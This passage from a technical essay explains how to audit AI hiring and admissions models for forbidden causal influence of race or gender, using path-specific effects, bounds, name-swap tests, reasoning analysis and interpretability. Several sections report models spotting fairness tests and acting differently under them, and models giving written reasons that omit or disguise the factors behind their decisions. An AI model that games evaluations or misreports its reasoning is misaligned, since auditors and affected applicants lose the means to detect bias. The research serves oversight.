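Most graphs have more than one mediator, and a rule may forbid several pathways at once. Pearl's general definition changes what travels along each arrow. On the chosen pathways, variables respond to the new value of the attribute. Everywhere else, they receive the values they would have had under the old one. The path-specific effect is the resulting change in the outcome:

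effect along F = E[Y(1 along F, 0 elsewhere)] − E[Y(0)]

If F contains every forbidden pathway, a compliant system should have an effect of zero, but a zero average is a weak guarantee because gains for some people can cancel losses for others. Kusner and colleagues therefore defined counterfactual fairness for individuals. If X stands for what is known about a person besides the attribute, they require that for every possible decision y and every other group a′,

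P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

Both sides have the same condition after the bar because they describe the same person, who belongs to group a. Chiappa and Gillam's path-specific version changes the attribute to a′ only along the forbidden pathways.

An invented scoring system shows how the two standards can disagree. Members of group 1 lose 6 marks on a test because their schools prepared them less well. They gain 4 on an essay because they have had more to overcome and can show it. The model then takes off another 3 marks for group itself. With A equal to 0 or 1,

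test = 60 + talent − 6A

essay = 10 + drive + 4A

score = test + essay − 3A

The rule permits only the pathway through the essay, and the university admits anyone who scores at least 85. An applicant from group 1 gets 64 on the test and 17 on the essay, so his talent must be 10 and his drive 3.

| Where his group changes to 0 | Test | Essay | Direct adjustment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (what happened) | 64 | 17 | −3 | 78 |
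| Along every pathway | 70 | 13 | 0 | 83 |
| Along forbidden pathways only | 70 | 17 | 0 | 87 |

The university would have rejected him with a score of either 78 or 83, so its decision satisfies counterfactual fairness. The decision is unfair under the path-specific standard, because he would have scored 87 without the forbidden influence. In the first comparison, the credit for his essay, which the rule allows him to keep, offset part of the harm.

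Comparing two similar applicants from different groups can give a different result from changing one applicant's group. Suppose a second model rates applicants only on talent. Two people both get 64 on the test, but the one from group 0 has a talent of 4 and the one from group 1 has a talent of 10. The model rates them differently, so an auditor who matches people by test mark would find an effect of group. Yet changing either person's group would leave that person's talent and rating unchanged. Kusner and colleagues use a similar example to show that a counterfactually fair decision can fail this kind of matched comparison.

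Calculating the effect for one applicant requires the equations, because averages can hide it. In the two-department example, the hard department admits 20 percent of each group, so its average direct effect is zero. The admissions table would be the same whether the department chose the same people whatever their group, or chose one 20 percent when it treated applicants as group 0 and a completely different 20 percent when it treated them as group 1. In the second case, group decides the outcome for 40 percent of applicants.

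The easy department rejects 50 of every 100 applicants from group 1. If it treated the same 100 people as members of group 0, it would admit 60. Between 10 and all 50 of the rejected applicants would then have been admitted, so the chance that group membership caused a given applicant's rejection could be from 20 to 100 percent. This uncertainty matters for a statute like Title VII, which protects individuals.

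Running an AI model twice on the same applicant's file, changing only the group label, removes part of this uncertainty, but it can't show what test mark the applicant would have earned at a different school.

### When the data are enough

Naimi et al. (2016) list four assumptions that estimates of a direct effect may require. For the two departments, they would be:

1. No unmeasured variable influences both group and admission.
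2. No unmeasured variable influences both choice of department and admission.
3. Group does not influence any variable that affects both choice of department and admission.
4. Group makes the same difference to admission in every department.

The example breaks the last assumption, but Pearl's formulas do not need it. The second is the one that Kruskal questioned at Berkeley.

Unmeasured influences on the decision are less of a problem for an AI model than for a human committee, because the model computes its decision from its inputs and an engineer can record all of them. However, the auditor's graph may describe those inputs incompletely. If the graph includes the perseverance shown in an essay but not the essay's polish, and well-known schools coach pupils to show both, the effect of polish will look like an effect of perseverance. The auditor also needs to know how the attribute influences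 the mediators, which happens in society, outside the model.

To calculate 0.41, the auditor combined the choices people make as members of group 0 with the way departments treat members of group 1. Even with perfect measurement, this requires assuming that Y(1, m) is independent of M(0), meaning that the department someone would choose in group 0 gives no information about how each department would respond to that person in group 1. Nobody belongs to both groups, so no record of actual applicants can test this assumption. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) lists independence across hypothetical worlds separately from the usual assumptions about confounding.

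The assumption can make a large difference. Suppose the people who would choose the easy department as members of group 0 would get in there at a rate of only 0.4 as members of group 1, while everyone else would do better, keeping the average at 0.5. The mixed rate becomes 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.34, and the direct effect doubles to −0.14, even though the original table of admissions would be the same.

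As Pearl notes, Robins and Greenland pointed out in 1992 that measuring such an effect would mean testing the same people twice, under both conditions. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) avoids comparing hypothetical worlds by defining mediation through experiments that someone could eventually run. At the university, an experimenter could separate the group label on a file from the upbringing that shaped the applicant's choice. She would change the label on a random half of the applications from group 0 and compare the two halves' admission rates. She could then measure the rate for applications with the new label, whether it was 0.41, 0.34 or something else, instead of assuming it.

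This works well when a single label carries all the direct influence. It is harder with an essay, where many details can indicate a person's group, and it does not help when one mediator is on both permitted and forbidden pathways.

### When permitted and forbidden pathways share a mediator

The city that hires building inspectors faces this problem if it permits influence through site experience but forbids influence through the degree itself. Both pathways pass through the degree, because it helps graduates find site work, and they split after it.

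Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, proved that in such a case even the results of every possible experiment would not determine the effect along one branch. Their proof compares two models, which can be adapted to the city. Contractors give site work to every graduate and to nobody else. The city's model passes everyone who has a degree or site experience, and a random half of the rest. The population divides into three equal parts:

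| Part of the population | World 1: degree if white | World 1: degree if Black | World 2: degree if white | World 2: degree if Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Second third | yes | no | yes | no |
| Last third | yes | no | no | no |

In both worlds, two-thirds of people would have a degree if they were white and one-third if they were Black. No survey or experiment can distinguish the two worlds, because we can observe whether each person has a degree under only one of the two races.

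To measure influence along the forbidden pathway, the auditor starts with white applicants, 83 percent of whom pass in either world. She keeps their site experience the same but shows the model the degree they would have had if they were Black. In World 1, everyone has either a degree or site experience, so everyone passes. In World 2, the last third still has neither, and the pass rate stays at 83 percent. The effect is therefore either +17 percentage points or zero, depending on the world.

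Avin and colleagues call a variable like the degree a recanting witness, because the calculation requires it to have one value on one pathway and a different value on the other. They show that, in a graph without hidden confounders, a path-specific effect is identified exactly when there is no such variable. According to *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation* (2025), Shpitser extended the test to graphs with hidden confounders in 2013 by replacing single variables with connected groups of variables, called recanting districts.

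A medical example from Avin and colleagues shows that a small difference in the graph can determine whether an effect can be calculated. The AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics, so researchers cannot calculate how AZT would affect survival if it did not change antibiotic use. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so researchers can calculate how AZT would affect survival if it did not change painkiller use.

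*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) restates the condition as a rule that is easy to check on a graph: every arrow leaving the attribute must carry a single value. This explains why the "backward closed" condition from Okanović and colleagues works. It makes permitted and forbidden pathways separate at the first arrow out of race, so they never share a mediator.

The Berkeley case has the same problem in a less obvious form. Suppose a rule permits sex to affect admission through choice of department but not through preparation in maths. Preparation influences which departments applicants choose and can also influence whether a department accepts them. Even with a perfect record of every applicant's maths courses, an auditor could not isolate the effect through preparation alone. Without that record, she might not notice the problem and would calculate a number anyway. *Path-specific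 Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality* (2021) criticizes the standard definition for this, since more information ought to help. It offers another definition, under which the effect can be calculated even with a recanting witness. However, the new definition measures a different effect, and an auditor would have to show that this is the effect the rule is meant to limit.

In a linear model, the effect along each branch is identified despite the shared mediator, because each arrow adds the same amount for everybody and it no longer matters which individuals would gain or lose a degree. Without linearity, the combined effect of some pathways can still be calculated. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a graph with the same shape as the city's. Under standard assumptions, the direct effect and the effect through the later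 mediator alone are identified. The two effects through the earlier mediator are not identified separately, but their sum is. In both of the city's imaginary worlds, race lowers the pass rate from 83 to 67 percent through the degree as a whole, so the auditor could have measured the violation if the city had forbidden both branches.

### Bounds

Even when the data can't determine the exact size of an effect, they may still limit its range. In the city's case, the forbidden effect depends on the share of people who would have a degree if they were Black but not if they were white. Only a third of people would lack a degree if they were white, so this share is between zero and one-third. The model already passes half of these people, so the forbidden effect is half the share, or between 0 and 17 percentage points. Worlds 1 and 2 are the two ends of this range.

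Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, developed a general method for finding such limits. If the attribute and the decision each have two values, a person can respond to the attribute in only four ways, however complicated the hidden causes are. The person can pass in either group, fail in either, pass only in group 0 or pass only in group 1. The method treats the shares of these types as unknowns and does the same for every mediator. The observed data fix certain sums of the shares, and the effect is another sum, so linear programming can find its smallest and largest possible values. These are the tightest limits that the data and graph allow. The method can find limits for a population or an individual, depending on how much the auditor specifies about the person.

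Wu and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the true effect. With a shared mediator but no hidden confounder, the true effect was 0.1793 and the bounds were 0.1772 and 0.1836. An earlier method gave bounds of −0.2605 and 0.2656. They counted any effect beyond 0.1 in either direction as unfair, so only the new bounds were narrow enough to show that the effect was unfair.

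The bounds were far less useful when there was a hidden confounder and the effect was estimated for people with a particular set of characteristics. In one case the true effect was 0.1507 and the bounds ran from −0.4548 to 0.5452. All four intervals in that experiment were exactly 1 wide, the width they would have if the data put no limit on a person's chances in the counterfactual case. A hidden confounder can therefore leave the effect on an individual almost entirely unknown, though a shared mediator may be manageable.

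If the whole interval lies within the tolerance, the system is fair by this measure, and if it all lies outside, the system is unfair. Otherwise, the data are not enough to tell. Wu and colleagues also applied the method to a real data set of 65,123 people, examining the attribute's overall effect in eight groups defined by age, education and marital status. With their threshold of 0.1, the bounds show unfairness in four groups, fairness in one, and neither in the other three.

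The calculation becomes much larger as variables gain more causes, although Wu and colleagues note that only the variables responsible for the problem need the full calculation. It also assumes that the causal graph is correct, so if the auditor has left out an arrow, the bounds may be narrow and wrong.

### Sensitivity analysis

Bounds allow for the worst case, which is often too far-fetched to be helpful. Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden influence would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose the university says that the easy department's 10-point gap reflects the strength of applicants' references, which nobody recorded. In the simplest version of the calculation,

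observed gap = true gap + (effect of strong references on admission) × (difference between the groups in how common they are)

If strong references raise an applicant's chances by 25 percentage points, they would have to be 40 points less common in group 1 to explain the whole gap. The auditor can compare that difference with the ones she measured. If the groups never differ by more than 10 points on any recorded qualification, a 40-point difference in references is hard to believe.

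The adjustment can also increase the estimated penalty. If strong references were 20 points more common in group 1, the true penalty would be 15 points, not 10. Defendants tend to suggest hidden variables that shrink a gap, so an auditor should also test for ones that widen it. The hard department needs the same check. Its equal admission rates could hide a penalty if the few members of group 0 who apply there are weaker candidates.

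Kusner and colleagues note that a sensitivity analysis can be done in many ways. An auditor could therefore pick a range of assumptions that produces the verdict she prefers, so she should choose the range, like the direction of the change, before seeing the result.

### Reporting an effect that is not identified

An auditor who can't identify the required effect can mislead readers by reporting a similar one that she can calculate. In the city's case, if she reported the combined effect through the degree, −17 points, as the forbidden influence, she would include influence that the rule permits. In World 1 she would also get the sign wrong, because the forbidden part is positive.

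It would be more honest to report the combined figure under its own name, say that the forbidden part is not identified, and name the degree as the reason. The report should then show what each further assumption would add. With a tolerance of 5 points, it might contain this table:

| Assumption beyond the graph | Forbidden effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | between 0 and +17 points | undetermined |
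| At most 6 percent of people would have a degree only if they were Black | between 0 and +3 points | within tolerance |
| Nobody would have a degree only if they were Black | 0 | within tolerance |

Readers can now see that the verdict depends on a claim about education and ask for evidence about it. The strictest assumption seems reasonable where Black pupils have worse schools, but a scholarship reserved for Black students could make it false. The scholarship's enrolment records would help show whether 6 percent is a generous limit, although no record could establish what the same students would have done if they had been white.

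The city could also change the question by revising its rule to permit both branches or forbid both. That decision belongs to whoever has authority over the rule, and the auditor should not make it for them by quietly choosing an easier quantity to calculate.

An undetermined result is not evidence of compliance, and which side it hurts depends on who has the burden of proof. If a claimant has to prove that race influenced a decision along a forbidden pathway, an interval that includes zero may defeat the claim. If the city instead has to prove that its model stays within the rule, the same interval means that it has not yet done so.

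## Testing a model by its inputs, outputs and written reasons

An auditor can measure how an AI model responds to one detail of an applicant's file by changing that detail and running the model again, even without data on applicants' histories. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the auditor has to turn off the randomness or repeat each run many times.

### Swapping names

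The most common test changes only the applicant's name, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did when they sent résumés to employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran this test on 14 language models, using 24,024 pairs of candidates built for about 6,000 real job adverts. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one. The model had to output a yes or no decision on a phone interview.

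Only pairs in which the two candidates received different answers contribute to a gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12 percent of all pairs. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 percentage points, although two of those results would no longer be significant after a correction for testing so many models.

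A rule that forbids names from influencing a decision applies whichever group benefits. The net gap understates how often a name changes the answer, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the 3.0-point gap, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent, and most of those differences cancelled out. Some may have come from the particular names rather than from race, so an auditor should also swap one typically white name for another and count how many decisions change.

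Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned demographic comparisons showed a difference that remained significant after correction. In hiring, the models rated applications with Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, a very small difference in the same direction that Gao and colleagues found. The order of the candidates mattered about as much as any demographic effect, or more. The candidate listed first out of four gained 0.11 places in the ranking.

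The newer models also tended to identify the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked them to rank four copies of one application, under names suggesting four races, the models always ranked them as tied. They did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time. These ties are therefore weak evidence about how a model ranks real applicants, who are never identical.

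To disguise the test, Vohra and Ravikiran mixed applications of different quality so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level. The models' outputs then identified the request as a fairness test, unprompted, only 2 percent of the time, and the rankings still showed no significant effect of race. The hiring data were precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one an earlier benchmark had reported, but the lending and triage data were not.

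Balancing is easy to get wrong. In one check, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions, and applications with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower. Those names happened to be on weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications under different names, the effect of the rewording shrank to 0.01.

### What changes along with a name

A name swap measures how the model responds to the name when the essay, school and work history stay the same. It therefore gives no information about the permitted pathway from race through experience to a quality shown in the file. The result may combine a bonus for race, a guess about income, education or citizenship, and a different interpretation of another line in the file, such as treating fluent Spanish as a skill under one name and as a native language under another.

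Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, show how much the result of a swap test depends on what is swapped. They made male and female versions of 2,484 anonymous résumés, keeping jobs, education and skills the same but changing the name, title and pronouns, and also the wording. For example, the female version might describe an "understanding" professional and people manager, and the male version a "technical" professional and technical lead. Five models, each playing two kinds of recruiter, estimated a salary for each version. In all ten combinations of model and recruiter, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0 to 2.8 percent.

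On 300 of the résumés, Keita and colleagues varied the two kinds of cue separately. The male wording raised the estimate in every model and role they tested. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four of eight, where they accounted for between about a third and three-fifths of the gap. The effect of the name, title and pronouns clearly runs along a forbidden pathway. The effect of the wording is harder to classify, because "technical lead" may describe a real difference in skill, or it may be how men tend to describe the job that women call managing people. An auditor who changed both kinds of cue together and reported "the effect of gender" would have hidden that question.

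Dialect conveys even more besides race. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on requests for health, salary and legal advice, signalling the user's race through a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation or African American English. For each question, it measured how far the cue moved the answer from the one the model gave without it. Two different lists of Black names moved the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99, but the correlation between dialect and the other cues was only about 0.49. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues made the answers more favourable to Black users and others made them less favourable.

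Rewriting a question in dialect changes its grammar as well as what it suggests about the writer. If a university permits credit for formal writing, a lower score for an essay in dialect could reflect race, a judgement about formality or both. Small edits have the same problem, since changing the AME church in the church essay to a Lutheran one changes the author's likely race, but perhaps also her likely region and income.

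If a proxy does not affect one model's decisions, a different proxy still might, and the same proxy might affect another model. In *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), three models changed how urgently they treated identical symptoms when the prompt stated the patient's socioeconomic status. Only Gemini Flash responded reliably to a ZIP code that suggested that status.

Some critics object to holding the rest of the file fixed. In an example from Alvarez and Ruggieri's *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025), a bank refuses a loan to a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. The usual test compares her with men who have similar figures. Alvarez and Ruggieri instead compare her with men whose salary and balance are close to 50,796 and 13,852, the figures she would have had as a man under the causal model they assume.

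Under a pathway rule, the right comparison depends on what the bank may count. If it may count both salary and balance, the usual test is correct, and an auditor using the alternative would blame the bank for influence that the rule permits. If it may count neither, the alternative is correct. If it may count only salary, the auditor needs to compare the woman with a third man, who has her actual salary and the balance she would have had on that salary as a man. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that the causal model behind such figures represents an agreed view of the problem, which may not be the right one.

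### Splitting a gap into qualifications and proxies

Name swaps remove any real differences in qualifications between groups, so they can't show how much of a score gap those differences explain. *PopResume* keeps the differences. Its 60,884 invented résumés imitate those of American nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers aged 18 to 44. A national population survey supplied gender, race, age, state and education, and a long-running household study supplied years of experience. First names came from official records for each gender and birth year, and surnames from census figures for each race. Fixed rules then turned each profile into a résumé.

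Four language models scored the text of the résumés from 0 to 100 for suitability. Four vision-language models scored pictures of the résumés, with and without a photograph of the applicant. The tests covered two protected attributes, gender and race, for a total of 120 cases. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures describe older systems.

The analysis divides the total effect of the attribute into a direct effect and an indirect one, and divides the indirect effect again into a part through qualifications (education and experience) and a part through proxies (name and state). Qualifications and proxies may influence each other, so the size of each part depends on which one changes first. *PopResume* uses the average of the two orders. An invented example shows the calculation, with the direct effect of being male already included in every cell:

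| Average score | Women's names and states | Men's names and states |
|---|---|---|
| Women's qualifications | 70 | 71 |
| Men's qualifications | 74 | 77 |

Switching to men's qualifications adds 4 points if the proxies have not yet changed and 6 if they have, so the average effect through qualifications is 5. The same method gives 2 for the proxies, and the two effects add up to the full 7. Averaging guarantees this, but it is a convention. An auditor could equally well defend using a single order, which would put the effect through qualifications at 4 or 6.

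*PopResume* describes five patterns. A case can fit more than one of them, and some fit none.

| Pattern | Cases |
|---|---|
| A direct effect, although the résumé never states the attribute | 49 of 80 |
| Direct and indirect effects that cancel out | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| An effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

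In GPT-4o-mini's scores for software developers, opposing effects cancelled out. Men scored 0.03 points lower than women overall, which is indistinguishable from zero. They gained 1.63 points through qualifications but lost 0.78 through proxies and 0.88 through the direct effect. If a rule permits only the qualifications pathway, the forbidden influence is about 1.7 points in favour of women. This is small on a 100-point scale, but it could decide many cases near a cut-off, and an auditor who compared only average scores would have missed it.

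Adding a photograph to the résumé noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of the 20 comparisons. For InternVL2, one of the vision-language models, the direct effect in favour of male construction labourers rose from 0.14 points to 7.36 with a photograph.

The split is only as reliable as its classification of variables. *PopResume* counts education as a qualification in all five occupations, including construction labouring. Duke Power made a similar assumption about diplomas and lost in court. *PopResume* also counts the applicant's state as a proxy, although it may matter for nurses because states issue nursing licences. An auditor with the data could try other classifications.

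The 49 direct effects are the hardest result to interpret. *PopResume* treats them as evidence that models infer gender or race from the résumé and use it. But a model that infers gender from a name is using the name, which belongs on the proxy pathway. The rules that generated these résumés let gender affect the text only through the name, state, education and experience, so the direct effect should be zero if the analysis measured all four exactly.

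A likely explanation is that *PopResume* measured résumé details coarsely. To keep its estimates stable, it sorted first names into typically male, typically female and neutral, with a threshold of 75 percent. It also grouped the states into four regions and education into three levels. A name that is 70 percent female and one that is 70 percent male both count as neutral, though a model can tell them apart. An associate's degree and a bachelor's degree fall in the same level. If men in that level are more likely to hold a bachelor's degree and the model rewards it, the extra points will look like a direct effect of gender even though they came from a qualification. The estimated direct effects may therefore include influence that the rule permits.

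*PopResume* also treats an effect as negligible whenever its confidence interval includes zero. For example, it classifies Llama 3.1 8B's scores for teachers as "qualifications only", with a permitted effect of 0.83 points in favour of men. But the confidence interval for the forbidden proxy effect runs from −0.58 to 0.67, so that effect could be nearly as large as the permitted one.

An auditor could avoid some of these problems by combining qualifications from the male profiles with full names from the female ones and running the model on these mixed résumés, instead of estimating their scores from grouped data. She should also plant a known bias along one pathway and check that her method finds it there. *PopResume* leaves that check to future work.

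### Explanations in a world where the answer is known

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built artificial worlds for testing explanation methods, which estimate how much a concept such as gender or education influenced a model's output. In one world, a model reads a personal statement and judges the applicant's quality. The researchers wrote the causal equations for this world, so they knew that gender affected the applicant's true quality only through mediators such as education and work experience.

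To create a counterfactual, the researchers changed one concept and recalculated everything it influences, while keeping the random factors fixed. GPT-4o then wrote a new statement from the updated facts, using the same narrative outline and background details about the author, with no randomness in its choice of words. The reference effect is the difference between the tested model's outputs for the original and new statements, and a good explanation method should reproduce it.

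All eight methods, tried on five models, fell well short of perfect accuracy. The best one looked for an existing statement that had the changed concept and was otherwise similar, judging similarity with a network trained for the same task. On the personal statements, its average error was 0.35, where 0 is perfect, and it ranked the effects of two changes correctly about 72 percent of the time. The three concepts that influenced GPT-4o most were work experience, education and race, but the method listed education, work experience and age, so an auditor relying on that list would have missed the influence of race.

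Asking a language model to rewrite the statement did much worse, with an error of 0.52 and the right order 52 percent of the time, which is close to chance. This was surprising because rewriting had beaten matching on an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews. People had written that benchmark's reference texts by making small edits, which language models imitate well. Toker and colleagues' references also include the consequences of a change, and the rewrites were based on guesses about those consequences.

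The right kind of text depends on the rule. Changing "he" to "she" and leaving the career alone holds education and experience fixed, which suits a rule that permits pathways through them. The *LIBERTy* counterfactual lets the change in gender alter both, so it measures the total effect. A test of a pathway rule would have to update some mediators and freeze others. This is possible in an artificial world, where every equation is available.

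This also affects how to read *LIBERTy*'s finding that GPT-4o responded only weakly to changes in race, gender and age. Toker and colleagues think its developers trained it to ignore such traits. But changing gender in their data also changes education and experience. GPT-4o may have given those less weight than the equations did, which would weaken its response to gender even if that training had not changed how it treated the word "she".

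### Reasons that leave something out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning were faithful, meaning that it contained the factors that produced the answer, an auditor could read it to find out which pathway the model had used.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for factors that change a model's decisions without appearing among its stated reasons. They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. A separate language model proposed factors that might matter and wrote two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. The researchers flagged a factor if it significantly shifted the decisions and the tested model cited it in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision flipped.

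Two versions of one loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing debt that was too high relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped. In hiring, five of the seven models had an unreported preference for women, and five had one for applicants with Black-sounding names, mostly of 3 to 5 points.

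Training a model to reason at length did not clearly lead it to report more of the factors that affected its decisions. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had as many unreported factors in loan decisions as a related model without that training. Grok 4.1 Fast's ordinary responses discussed one race-related factor 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. But discussing a factor does not mean that the response accurately describes its effect on the decision. Grok's responses sometimes described an applicant's background as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting", and only a rerun with the background changed could show whether that was true.

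Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method by instructing a model to secretly favour certain applicants. The method caught 34 of 40 such biases. It can still misjudge a model whose reasoning cites a proxy for race without mentioning race. They also say that tests of this kind, which look only at inputs and outputs, can't separate the exact causal pathways.

Telling a model to be fair may not fix the problem either. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* found that the effect of a patient's socioeconomic status was largely absent from the stated reasoning and persisted despite a direct instruction to avoid bias.

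### How a job-related reason can carry race

A factor that a model omits from its reasoning might still change which other reasons it gives. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Thought Branches*. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, whether to interview candidates for a mid-level IT job. They kept each résumé the same but varied the name to suggest a Black or white man or woman. They chose eight résumés for which the model's decision often varied between runs, and generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each résumé under each name type.

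They then restarted the model after each sentence of its reasoning to measure how that sentence changed the chance of an interview, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. Sentences that called the candidate overqualified made rejection much more likely. For some résumés, sentences about skills the job did not need, such as speaking two languages, had the same effect.

Macar and colleagues compared the model's reasoning about Black women with its reasoning about white men, the two groups with the largest difference in decisions. Sentences that helped a candidate tended to appear more often for the group the model favoured, although the correlation was modest, at 0.25. Using a regression, they estimated that on average 77.5 percent of the gap in decisions went along with differences in which sentences appeared. The result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés. Models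 almost never mention ethnicity or gender as a reason in such tests.

A reason contributes to the gap roughly as follows:

contribution = (difference in how often the reason appears) × (change in the interview rate when it appears)

Suppose the model's written reasons describe a candidate as overqualified in 40 percent of runs under one name and 20 percent under the other, and that this reason lowers the chance of an interview by 30 percentage points. The name then lowers the first candidate's chance by 6 percentage points through this reason alone. Because the reason is relevant to the job and may be true of both candidates, a lawyer who read the reasoning for either of them would find nothing wrong with it.

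The pathway here is race → name → choice of reasons → decision. Under a rule like the essay exception, the decision should not change, because both files show the same qualifications. The rule permits influence through the quality in the file, which is a different variable from the model's remarks about that quality. The pathway looks permitted because its last step is about qualifications, and an auditor who used the model's remarks as the mediator would classify most of this gap as legitimate.

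A compliance record that lists each quality the AI reader credited to an applicant has the same weakness. Its quotations could all be accurate even if the AI reader looked harder for strengths in some applicants than in others.

The 77.5 percent figure needs some caution because it comes from one small model and eight résumés that Macar and colleagues selected for their close decisions. The regression also shows only that reasons and decisions were correlated. If the name had already tilted the model towards rejection, the model might have written "overqualified" to fit that decision, and the regression would wrongly attribute the name's earlier influence to that sentence.

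A second experiment makes it less likely that the written reasons have no effect on the answer. Macar and colleagues gave another model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They took reasoning that had followed the hint without mentioning it, and pasted its opening sentences into a new prompt without the hint. The model chose the hinted answer more often as they pasted more sentences, usually with a gradual increase, so the text itself was carrying the hint's influence. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which a hidden factor biases many small choices about what to recall and when to reconsider, so there may be no single false statement to find.

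An auditor could run the same test on résumés by pasting the reasoning that the model wrote under one name into the same file under another name. If the decision changes to match the pasted reasoning, the model's choice of reasons affects the decision. If the decision stays the same as the one the model originally made under the file's own name, most of the name's influence does not pass through the written reasoning.

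She should also compare reasons across hundreds of matched files that differ only in the cue, instead of reading explanations one at a time. In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, the models described women with more words about warmth and fewer about drive. Most of that difference came from the descriptive wording the researchers had put in the résumés. The name, title and pronouns alone rarely had a significant effect.

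Even a careful comparison of this kind can't show what happened before the model wrote its first sentence. If the name had already changed how the network represented the candidate's experience, both the reasons and the decision would follow from that change, and the evidence for it would be in the activations.

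## Tracing the attribute inside the model

An engineer who has a model's weights can record or change any activation while the model reads a file. This lets her look for the influence of a name or a church mentioned in the file before the model writes anything. But she has to distinguish between two causal graphs, because a pathway that the rule permits in one can look just like a pathway that it forbids in the other.

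### The applicant's graph and the model's graph

One causal graph describes the world that produced the applicant. Her race influences her experiences, which influence her perseverance, and she shows some of that perseverance in an essay. The other graph describes the model's computation, which runs from the text of her file through intermediate activations to a score. Each arrow in this second graph is arithmetic that an engineer can read from the weights. Race enters it only as words and clues in the text, and perseverance appears only if some group of activations happens to represent the perseverance shown in the essay.

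The essay exception in *SFFA* is a rule about the first graph. The influence of race on perseverance that it permits took place in the applicant's life, and any effect it had was already in the file when the model began to read. Suppose an auditor finds activations that rise when an essay shows perseverance, and finds that clues about race affect the score only by changing those activations. If two essays describe the same conduct and the activations are higher for the one that mentions a Black church, the model is giving credit for race, even though the auditor could draw the pathway as race → perseverance → score.

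Anyone who tests a model from the inside has to state which activations align with which variables. Mossé and colleagues point out that a researcher could align any model with any other, so the alignment also has to pass their test for a causal abstraction. They describe an approximate version of that test, which is probably the most an auditor can expect a neural network to pass.

### Why effects inside a network are easy to calculate

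Nobody can observe the same applicant as both a Black and a white person, so calculations about the world need assumptions about hypothetical people. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that a network avoids this problem because a researcher can run it on the same text with any change she likes. She records the model's activations on two versions of a file, then runs it on the first version with some activations replaced by those from the second. This last run gives the mixed quantity Y(a, M(b)) directly, so she doesn't have to infer it from other people's records.

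Splicing can separate two pathways even when they share a mediator. The city's auditor could not do this for the two branches leading out of the degree, but an engineer can duplicate any part of a network's computation, feed the original text to one copy and the altered text to the other, and send each result down a different branch.

It is hard to know which activations represent which concept. Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, has 18 layers and represents each word or piece of a word with 2,048 numbers at each layer. An essay of 500 pieces therefore produces about 18 million unlabeled numbers.

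### Probes

The simplest way to search for a concept is to train a probe, a small separate model that predicts a property from activations. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes probes as simple linear or logistic regressions. An auditor would collect the model's activations on a few thousand essays, label each essay with its author's race, train the probe on most of them, and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the probe identifies race correctly 95 percent of the time from the activations at layer 12, information about race is present at that layer.

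Even if a probe can read the attribute from a model's activations, the model may not use it. A model that knows a lot about American churches will probably represent that the AME Church is historically Black, whether or not this affects the score. Vig and colleagues add that it is hard to separate what the model has learned from what the probe itself has learned. They also cite work in which probes meant to detect bias had picked up accidental patterns in their training data and failed on new data. Low probe accuracy is also weak evidence that the information is absent, since it may be in a form that a simple probe can't read. An auditor can use probes to decide where to look, but has to change the activations to find out whether they affect the score.

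### Swapping components between two runs

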